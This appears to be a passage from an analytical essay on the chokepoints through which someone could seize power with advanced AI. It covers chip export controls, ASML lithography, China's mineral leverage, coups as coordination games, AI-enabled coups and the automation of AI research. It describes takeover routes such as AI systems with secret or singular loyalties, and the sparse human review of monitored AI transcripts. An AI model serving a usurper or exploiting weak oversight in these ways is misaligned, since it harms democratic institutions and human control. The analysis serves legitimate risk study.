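Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to show that a chipmaker, like a carmaker short of magnets, has more to fear from losing a cheap input than from paying more for it. Let C be the cost of making a chip, p the price of one input, and θ the share of C that goes on that input. Then

∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ,

which means that a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the cost of the chip by θ per cent. Suppose gallium accounted for a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price doubled, the chip would cost 0.1 per cent more, and even a tenfold rise would add less than 1 per cent. If the chipmaker could get no gallium at all, it could not make the chip at any price.

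The holder of such an input gets its leverage by withholding it or threatening to. But buyers can stockpile it cheaply because it makes up a small share of their costs. The world produced only about 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025.

Hardware makes up most of the lifetime cost of a data centre, so a higher chip price directly reduces how much compute a developer can afford. A dominant chip designer can therefore limit its customers' compute by raising prices, without cutting anyone off.

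### What the American rules block

The United States has restricted these inputs more extensively than any other country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export licensing agency, issued its first broad rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It tightened the rule a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in any country, to stop the companies from buying chips through them. In May 2026 the bureau confirmed that this requirement still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

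Washington has direct authority over Nvidia and the big American cloud companies. It reaches foreign firms through the foreign direct product rule, under which a product made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used American technology. For example, the bureau once blacklisted 13 Chinese entities that were developing advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a US licence to deliver to them. The leading foundry, TSMC, is Taiwanese. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the bureau's controls on chipmaking equipment and on foreign-made products.

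The US government has also reversed its policy at times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and restricted exports of the unpublished trained parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce these rules. A year after the Biden rule, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began to consider each application on its merits.

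None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting American chips in someone else's data centre. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the seller reports the shipments.

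The threshold for a significant amount is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so around 750 H200s would reach the threshold. Developers use far more than that to train a frontier model. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

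Very few people had to agree to this change. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. The rule took effect on the day it was published, with public comment to follow. A president can therefore quickly change which foreigners can get compute. But these are export rules, so a president would need different legal powers to deny compute to domestic opponents.

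### The dispute over lithography

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never delivered one to China. The Dutch government licensed one export in 2018 but, under American pressure, did not renew the licence when it lapsed in 2019. ASML does sell China older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Chipmakers can use them to produce fairly advanced chips by repeating the printing steps.

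A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would target immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already delivered to China, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The US government would have 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from that country, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). Up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

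The Dutch trade minister told parliament in November that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. The government mainly wanted the MATCH Act removed from the annual US defence legislation, which Congress was likely to pass. By early December the Dutch parliament had written to Congress, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was looking for European support, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Congress had not yet voted.

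ASML's score of 10,000 means that it has no competitor in EUV machines, but it doesn't show who controls ASML. The Netherlands can withhold an export licence, as it has done for EUV since 2019. The United States can claim authority because the machines contain American technology, including light sources from an ASML subsidiary in California. ASML itself has the expertise and a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to keep selling. An actor using lithography as a chokepoint would need at least two of these three to cooperate, and the Dutch objections suggest that even a close ally's cooperation has limits.

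### Chips that are already installed

Export controls stop deliveries, but they leave the chips in existing data centres running. Under the November rule, for example, a data centre that already provided significant compute to Chinese companies has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a data centre that wants to grow, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it needs. The H200s that China buys while policy is relaxed will also keep working if policy tightens again.

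A developer that could not add chips would still fall behind in a race. The compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months, according to an estimate that Akimitsu cites. If that pace continued, a developer stuck with today's chips would have a quarter as much compute as its rivals after one year and a sixteenth after two. Its own AI would not get weaker, though, and could improve through better algorithms, which Sastry and colleagues list among the limits of compute governance because they let the same chips do more. A usurper could therefore use a cut-off to lengthen its lead, but not to disarm a rival that already had enough AI to resist. Likewise, a government could use a cut-off to hold back a usurper that had stocked up in advance, but not to disarm it.

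Servicing is a partial exception. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the part of the MATCH Act covering machines already in China could do more damage than a ban on new sales. It would reduce the output of existing factories, though chips already made would keep working.

Cloud computing is the step where a cut-off works fastest, but it is also among the least concentrated. A cloud company can end a customer's access almost at once, while a ban on chip sales hurts when the customer next needs to expand, and a ban on lithography machines may take years to reduce the supply of chips. But a customer that loses one cloud provider may well find another, so an actor in a hurry would have to control several cloud companies or persuade them to act together. A monopoly on lithography would suit only an actor that could wait for the chip supply to fall.

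Events since 2022 are also evidence against the simplest version of the view, that a country that cannot buy the best chips will not have advanced AI. Chinese organisations released more frontier models than American organisations did in 2025, three years after the first controls, and China is developing replacements for foreign chips. However, the number of releases does not show whose models were strongest. The controls may well have slowed Chinese developers, and a delay can matter a great deal if the leader uses the time to entrench itself.

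### A divided chain and China's counter-lever

Nvidia designs most AI chips but relies on TSMC to make them. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and the finished chips need memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Several of these firms could halt production, but none could make an AI chip alone. A usurper who captured TSMC and stopped its deliveries would still depend on the other firms for its own future chips, and they could retaliate. Such a chokepoint passes Fishman's test of hurting the holder less than everyone else only if the holder already has a large stock of chips.

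American law comes closest to covering the whole supply chain, but it has little power over China's refineries. China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply. By the cost-share argument, a price rise is less harmful than a loss of supply, and it is weak evidence of what a complete loss would do. China's 2025 rare-earth controls had a clearer effect, helping to persuade the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) to suspend its rule on blacklisted firms' subsidiaries for a year.

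How long China can keep this counter-lever depends on the mineral. Akimitsu compares where ores are found with where they are refined and finds that China's dominance comes mostly from the refineries it has built. China has about 1 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. It has 32 per cent of graphite reserves and processes 93 per cent of graphite. Other countries could build refineries too, but private firms that try must expect established Chinese producers to undercut them. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

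Gallium would be one of the easier minerals to replace. It is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so producers can add equipment to existing plants without opening a mine. One assessment put the potential supply from existing aluminium and zinc production at five times current output, and companies have announced projects in six countries since 2023. Rare-earth processing and tungsten are harder to replace. The usual magnet without rare earths is about a tenth as strong as a neodymium one, and substitutes for tungsten only reduce the amount needed. China could keep its leverage over both for years, while the United States and its allies keep theirs in lithography and chips, so each side can harm the other in return if it closes a chokepoint completely.

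## The view that the cooperation of soldiers and officials is the decisive chokepoint

Anyone who seizes a refinery, a payment network or a chip factory still needs soldiers to guard it and officials to run the country around it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this need for other people has limited every ruler so far, even dictators. Any of those people can refuse an order, stall, warn the press or change sides. Advanced AI could remove the limit by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey one person.

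Davidson and colleagues think a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy, where military coups have been very rare. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and public administration, and that can run robots able to do a soldier's job. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt a takeover.

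### A coup as a coordination game

The political scientist Naunihal Singh spent years asking officers why they had joined or resisted coups. His book *Seizing Power* (2014) combines interviews from Ghana with a database of coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains that Singh rejects two older accounts, which treat a coup either as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side or as a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side. Most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their politics had little to do with their choice and that they had backed whichever side looked more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

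Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted from the book in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers do not want to end up on the losing side, and they also fear a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls officers who backed the side they liked less because it had started to win and they wanted to avoid bloodshed.

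According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh models this with the battle of the sexes, a standard game in which two players prefer different outcomes but care most about making the same choice. Suppose an army has two units. Unit A would like the coup to succeed and unit B would like the government to survive, but both would rather be on the winning side than fight each other. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

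| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the coup** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| **A backs the government** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both units back the coup and one in which both back the government. In either, a unit that switched alone would go from a good result to the worst one. Which outcome the army reaches depends on what each unit expects of the other. Let p be the probability, in B's estimation, that A will back the coup. B expects 2p from joining the coup and 3(1 − p) from staying loyal, so it joins if

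2p > 3(1 − p), or p > 0.6.

A unit that prefers the government will therefore help to overthrow it once it is more than 60 per cent sure that the other unit will. Similarly, A will abandon a coup it favours if it thinks B has less than a 40 per cent chance of joining. In general, if a unit values victory for the side it prefers at a and victory for the other side at b, it switches when it thinks the probability that the other unit will back the other side exceeds a/(a + b). A unit with a mild preference switches easily, but one that values the two outcomes at 9 and 1 must be more than 90 per cent sure.

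This calculation does not depend on how much true support each side has. Davidson gives an example in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview. A tenth of the army takes the main government buildings, frightens the senior commanders into silence and announces that the whole army supports it. The other nine-tenths may all prefer the old government, but they hear no one object to the announcement and cannot safely find out what the others think, because an officer who asks around risks being seen as an enemy of the new regime.

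This is why plotters often head for the radio station. Singh calls the technique "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. Another version, which Davidson takes from Singh's book, is to gather the top generals in a room, tell them they have all agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects.

In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the coup plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them, and the support of the military's leaders. But Yeltsin's camp persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit and that troops were deserting them. The plotters came to believe their soldiers would disobey, and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

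During a coup, soldiers across the country watch the same few signals to guess what the others will do. As a result, they can switch their obedience from one ruler to another in a day. Whoever controls those signals holds something close to a chokepoint for a short time.

### How few soldiers it has taken

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes* reports a later count from the same data, with 491 attempts and 245 successes. A success rate of about half is high for such a dangerous undertaking, partly because officers who doubt that others will follow them tend to give up before anyone notices.

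Davidson and colleagues argue that an automated force would not have to be large, because a small number of soldiers has sometimes been enough for a coup. They take three examples from Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020): 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only 10 in Ghana.

The Gabon case is weaker evidence than it sounds. Davidson and colleagues date the coup to 1963 and call it successful. Marshall's *Conflict Trends in Africa* dates it to February 1964. It lasted two days before French paratroopers put President Léon M'Ba back in office, so it fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test for success. The 150 men were also not a tiny force in a country whose army had about 600, although the rebels included some police and gendarmes.

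According to Baynham's *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa*, 60 paratroopers removed General Christophe Soglo from power in Dahomey in December 1967. Soglo had tried to use army units to break workers' strikes, but one of his officers, Major Kouandété, disliked that kind of work and turned his men against Soglo. Baynham also notes that 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966.

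The smallest force on record may be the one that brought Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer, back to power in Ghana on 31 December 1981. Talking Drums (1983), a magazine highly critical of the government's response, put the number who started the coup at about eight, close to De Bruin's ten. But the CIA's *Ghana* (1982), written four weeks after the coup, mentions retired soldiers and a small group of enlisted men who rallied soon after it began, and describes most of the military as apathetic. The rest of the army did nothing, as Rawlings needed.

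After Rawlings took the capital, he still did not have a working state. The CIA noted that he was struggling to persuade prominent civilians to serve, that the main trade union body gave him only lukewarm support, and that the country had about two months' supply of petrol. He stayed in power until 2001, but to do so he had to win the cooperation of a great many people and, later, elections.

These cases also come from the kinds of country where coups are most common. Singh told Democracy Paradox that these are poor countries, countries that have had coups before, and countries whose governments are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian. By his count, 80 per cent of sub-Saharan African countries had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000. A past success leads officers to expect another, so the next plotters have less persuading to do. Davidson told AXRP that American soldiers,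 by contrast, are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too. A general who announced a coup in the United States would struggle to raise anyone's estimate of p above a few per cent.

The world also became less tolerant of coups. Singh estimates that there were about ten attempts a year during the Cold War and fewer afterwards, once foreign governments and lenders began to cut off support to military regimes. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he counted six successful coups and three failed ones in twelve months but saw no sign of a return to Cold War levels. Even so, the norm against coups has weakened, and ADF Magazine counts 11 African countries that have had military takeovers since 2020.

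### What a machine's loyalty does to the game

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person rather than the law or an institution. Human units consider what other units will do before they commit themselves, which a unit of robots with singular loyalty to the president would not need to do.

In the two-unit game, suppose that A consists of such machines and that B knows it. B then puts p at 1. Because a/(a + b) is always below 1, B's best reply is to follow, however much it dislikes the coup. The leader does not need to persuade, bribe or deceive anyone in B. Partial automation could be dangerous mainly because a force whose behaviour is certain may determine what everyone else does.

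A few automated units in an army would decide the outcome only if soldiers in the other units thought the automated ones strong enough to win or expected most of their colleagues to stand aside. Davidson argues that the second condition might be easy to meet. If a tenth of a force were loyal to the plotter, that tenth would be enough as long as the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

An army that expected to be replaced might also stage a coup first. Rulers have long protected themselves with presidential guards and other forces outside the army's command. De Bruin finds that this makes coups less likely to succeed, but she warns that it can cause enough resentment to provoke new attempts (Duck of Minerva, *6+1 Questions*, 2021). A robot guard that answered only to the president would be especially provocative. The danger to the president would come after the officers understood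 the plan but before the machines could defeat them.

Davidson and colleagues do not expect machines to be unconditionally loyal by default, because armies and governments will face pressure to make them follow the law. They describe a more ordinary way that military robots could come to carry out at least some illegal orders. Tension with a rival power rises, and the armed forces hurry to buy robots that can replace soldiers. The head of state points out that he is commander-in-chief and that the robots should obey his orders. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should prevail when the two conflict.

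A president with no plan for a coup may want obedient military robots because they are useful, and discover only later that they make a coup possible. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow the military to program robots to follow the commander-in-chief alone. Robots have no established equivalent of the oath to the Constitution that human soldiers swear.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes four military routes to a coup. The first is an over-obedient command structure. The second is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone outside the chain of command. In the third, an attacker with far better AI than anyone else breaks into military systems. The fourth is a rapid and secret build-up of a private force, the only route that would work if the regular armed forces had not automated at all. The last three depend mainly on having much stronger AI than the people who might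 stop the coup. The first does not, because the leader can start from authority he already has.

### Officials, strikes and the work of governing

Officials have sometimes stopped a coup that the army did not. In March 1920, troops occupied Berlin and installed the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The rest of the German army would not fire on them, and the elected government fled. Workers then began a general strike that shut down the city. Senior civil servants refused to take Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Orbach lists this coup among the important cases that Singh's sample leaves out by starting in 1950.

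Refusing an order can also work even if someone else carries it out. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. But the public saw from the refusals that something was badly wrong. Within weeks Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

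Automated administration would weaken both kinds of resistance. A strike by tax inspectors achieves little if software assesses the taxes. Officials cannot slow down an improper order, ask for it in writing or show it to a journalist if the order never reaches a person. Davidson and colleagues are particularly worried about automation in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

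AI would also let the executive do more with its existing powers. Most governments have laws that they enforce only occasionally, because enforcement takes staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could apply every tax rule and licensing condition to opponents while leaving supporters alone. Each case might be lawful by itself. This would help with backsliding, the step-by-step removal of checks from within the political system, more than with a sudden coup. Davidson considers backsliding the more realistic danger in rich democracies even without AI, and cites Hungary and Venezuela.

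Citizens might lose some of their economic leverage over the government too. Rulers who live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens than rulers who need to tax them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that taxes on a few very profitable AI companies could have the same effect. If the state no longer depended on taxing most people's work, their refusal to work would threaten it less.

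If it worked, automation would help more with keeping power than with taking it. A conventional dictator has to keep rewarding the allies who could remove him, such as generals and party bosses. Davidson and colleagues point out that an AI-backed ruler could replace even these allies. The regime would then have far fewer insiders who could defect. It might also avoid the loss of administrative reach that Mann associates with despotism, since machines would not perform worse out of fear.

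But a leader must first get the machines into the ministries, which requires the cooperation of the officials they will replace. Those officials control budgets and contracts and know how their departments work. They would also lose their jobs, so even the politically indifferent would have a reason to object. A leader could reduce the resistance by going slowly and presenting each step as a way to save money, but he would then depend on human staff for years. Even a fully automated ministry would need people to maintain its buildings, power lines and data centres until robots could do that work.

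### How far automation has gone

Few military units are automated so far. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for anyone to stage a coup by taking control of them. Machines have proved capable of a lot of fighting in Ukraine, but people generally direct them. Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, for example, said that in December 2024 it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones. The human operators who controlled them remotely could each have refused.

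The cost of humanoid robots may not deter armies for long. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price spread over its life, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But they add that robots would need significant technical progress before they could match people at every physical task.

Civil services mostly use AI to help officials, who remain responsible for the decision. Some governments want to go further. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and said it would take over public tenders to end corruption. An honest government might want to automate such work because software does not take bribes. But unlike an official, who might resign in protest or warn a newspaper, software will not raise the alarm unless its developers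 design it to.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban the weapons. Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is departmental policy and not a statute, an administration can rewrite it without Congress.

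In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding, which the White House included in its written account of the meeting, did not extend to other military decisions.

Even an agreement requiring human control over every military decision would do little to prevent a coup. Such rules exist mainly to stop machines from killing by mistake or starting a war, and an order from a responsible person satisfies them. A president who personally ordered ten thousand robots to surround parliament would be following these rules. To protect against a coup, a rule would have to specify how many people must agree to an order, and who they are.

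### Could the machines refuse?

Developers could build military AI to reject unlawful orders, and such machines might resist coups better than people in one respect. The officers in Singh's account followed the likely winner because they feared defeat and civil war. Rumours about what everyone else was doing would not sway a machine that reliably backed the lawful government. In the two-unit game, such a machine would keep p near zero for the human units around it, making a coup harder to start than it is today.

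Davidson and colleagues support this approach but list several difficulties. Laws, orders and ethical norms often conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. An AI system may know little about events beyond what its commanders tell it, so they could mislead it more easily than they could mislead a soldier, who can also get information from family or a phone. A plotter with a powerful AI adviser could search for the legal argument most likely to persuade the AI systems, including loopholes that no human officer would take seriously.

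Armed forces may not want machines that refuse illegal orders. Designers currently build military AI to follow instructions and leave legal judgement to human operators. A general preparing for war will worry that a weapon might judge an order illegal mid-battle and refuse it. The stricter the weapon's standards, the more often it will also refuse lawful orders.

Refusal may also be too weak a safeguard. If most automated units stood still when given a disputed order, they would behave like the apathetic Ghanaian army of 1981, and a small force willing to act could win. Some units would have to actively defend the government, and they would need a way to identify the lawful government when two people claim to lead it. Dividing command among several officials, or buying systems from several suppliers, would reduce reliance on any one machine's decisions.

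### Does legitimacy still matter?

Critics of Singh think he gives too little weight to what soldiers and citizens believe is right. Orbach notes that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and thinks other countries would have given a different picture. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers led by junior officers killed several leading figures and occupied much of the city centre. Some undecided officers were starting to lean towards the rebels when Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the rising down. Most Japanese regarded him as divine, and after his order nobody important could support the rebels.

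The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 faced a similar obstacle. They assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but both sides assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived. Once the radio announced that he had survived, their claim was no longer believable.

These cases weaken the coordination account less than Orbach suggests. Hirohito's order and Hitler's survival mattered largely because every officer could infer from them what every other officer would do. But they do show that there are limits to what plotters can make people believe. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, makes a related point about a failed coup in Ghana in 1967. Singh thinks the coup nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages, yet it collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested them.

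In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced their victory, much as they should have under Singh's theory. President Erdogan reached the public through a phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that one broadcast no longer decides whether a coup succeeds in a country with many channels, and that Singh was wrong to dismiss street protest.

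Protest works best when soldiers will not shoot. Singh himself describes the uprisings in the Philippines, Tunisia and Egypt as partly coups, because the armies refused to fire on the crowds and helped to push the leader out. Automated forces could make such refusals impossible. Legitimacy restrains a ruler through the people who must carry out his orders, so it would matter much less inside an army of machines trained to ignore it. It would still affect the engineers, officers and legislators who decide what the machines obey, so public opinion may matter most when they make that decision.

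Foreign governments may also refuse to accept the result of a coup. French troops ended the Gabonese coup of 1964, and an attempt in Benin in late 2025 failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force stepped in. Stronger neighbours could also reverse a coup carried out by a robot army in a small state, but no outside power might be strong enough to reverse one in the country with the most advanced AI.

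## The view that exclusive access to the strongest models is decisive

A small group with far better AI than anyone else could use it to help get an army, a payment network or a chip factory, so it might not need to control any of these at the start. Davidson and colleagues list the AI abilities that would matter most: working out which officials to win over and which gaps in a constitution to use, swaying the public, designing weapons without human staff who might go to the press, and hacking the systems that run other people's weapons.

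A large enough lead in AI would also pass Fishman's three tests for a chokepoint. One actor would have the model, nobody else could get anything as good for a while, and the holder would lose little besides sales by withholding it.

### Decisive strategic advantage

People who hold this view often talk about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could gain military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. Taking over one country would require less, since a group would only have to be far ahead of that country's other institutions. But if that country was far ahead of others in AI, Davidson and colleagues think a coup there could eventually give the coup's leaders control of the world.

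*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine and traces it through its supporters' writings. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that whoever controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could quite possibly seize power from any force without it. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compared the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warned that it could build an unshakable totalitarian regime. Amodei has written that democracies may be able to turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable advantage.

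Amadori and colleagues describe two doctrines that rival the dominance doctrine. One expects superintelligent AI to escape its owners' control, so that nobody wins the race. The other expects AI to take over much human work without giving anyone weapons that could defeat everyone else. Even supporters of the dominance doctrine rarely treat a takeover as certain. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

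### How a small lead could become a large one

The expected mechanism is a feedback loop in AI research. Better models find better ways to train models, which produces still better models, and progress speeds up with each round. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, to explain why companies would want to complete the loop. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it almost instantly, the whole process can run at most

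1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as before. Automating half the work can at most double the pace. Automating 90 per cent allows a tenfold gain, and automating 99 per cent a hundredfold gain. The few tasks left to humans then hold everything up, and a company in a race will be tempted to hand those over too. Anthropic says that sessions of its Claude models already spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input.

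Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. That would be nine times the old pace. A company that reached this point four months before its nearest rival could be three years of ordinary progress ahead by the time the rival got there. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, and ChatGPT. If AI only doubled the pace, the same head start would become a lead of eight months of ordinary progress. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research.

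80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the loop might also never start, or might fizzle quickly and let others catch up. Compute is one likely limit, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Pistillo and colleagues mention an estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people, but a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than leading companies make today. If that is right, a leader with superb AI researchers would still need a steady supply of chips, and a government able to cut off that supply could slow it down.

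A leader might have other ways to stay ahead. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of companies at the frontier, and think a government might merge the remaining ones into a single project for security reasons. The leader could also buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their work. They take trends toward more competition less seriously, although more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Cheaper methods, theft of models and the prospect of large profits could bring in more competitors.

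### What AI already contributes to AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The first four rows of the table come from company reports that Pistillo and colleagues collected. The last row comes from METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, as Globaia reports.

| Measure | Figure |
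|---|---|
| New code at Anthropic written by Claude | over 90% (November 2026) |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February 2026), 26% (August 2026) |
| AI agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | about 30,000 (August 2026) |
| Workdays of AI effort per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 (November 2026) |
| Anthropic's pace of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times (October 2026) |

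Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, which can rise much faster than the pace of research. METR's estimate is more useful for judging the feedback loop because it concerns how fast models improve. METR thinks AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The estimate is also uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It also found that the gain came mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

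Earlier evidence was weaker. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR concluded that the survey was too small and too loosely framed to show much about overall risk, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

How much staff productivity speeds up overall progress is also disputed. After employees reported roughly fourfold productivity gains from a new model, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take gains of roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the reported gains but guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. METR later found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's much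 higher threshold, although progress on well-specified tasks may exaggerate overall progress.

People still choose the main research directions and decide which models to release. AI would have to take over these jobs to develop its own successors without help, and it is getting better at some of them. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to develop its own successors without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

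### From a leading company to a few people

A company could be far ahead of its rivals without any one person being able to use that lead to seize power. Many employees can currently use a new model months before the public, often in versions with few safeguards. If some of them saw the model helping with a coup, they could refuse to continue or warn others, much as soldiers and officials can.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why this group of insiders may shrink. First, a company that has built a model capable of designing weapons has good reason to keep it away from most of its staff, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, and a head of state could ask for access on national security grounds. Second, researchers whose work AI has taken over no longer need access to the model. Tight security and efficient research are both sensible policies, but they could leave a handful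 of senior people in charge of an enormous AI workforce.

Employees at the companies already review only a small fraction of AI activity. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Because the monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see about one in a million transcripts or fewer. Employees can still learn about misconduct in other ways, such as from colleagues or unexplained chip use. But a plotter whose accomplices were all AI systems would have to worry about far fewer people than a general planning a coup.

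### A million workers or ten billion

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers the largest AI company could run in 2030. They use a projection by the research group Epoch AI, which is equivalent to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assume that it runs at 40 per cent of capacity:

10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or about 10²³ operations a second.

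Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI could do a person's work with the same amount of computation as a brain, the number of copies the company could run would lie between

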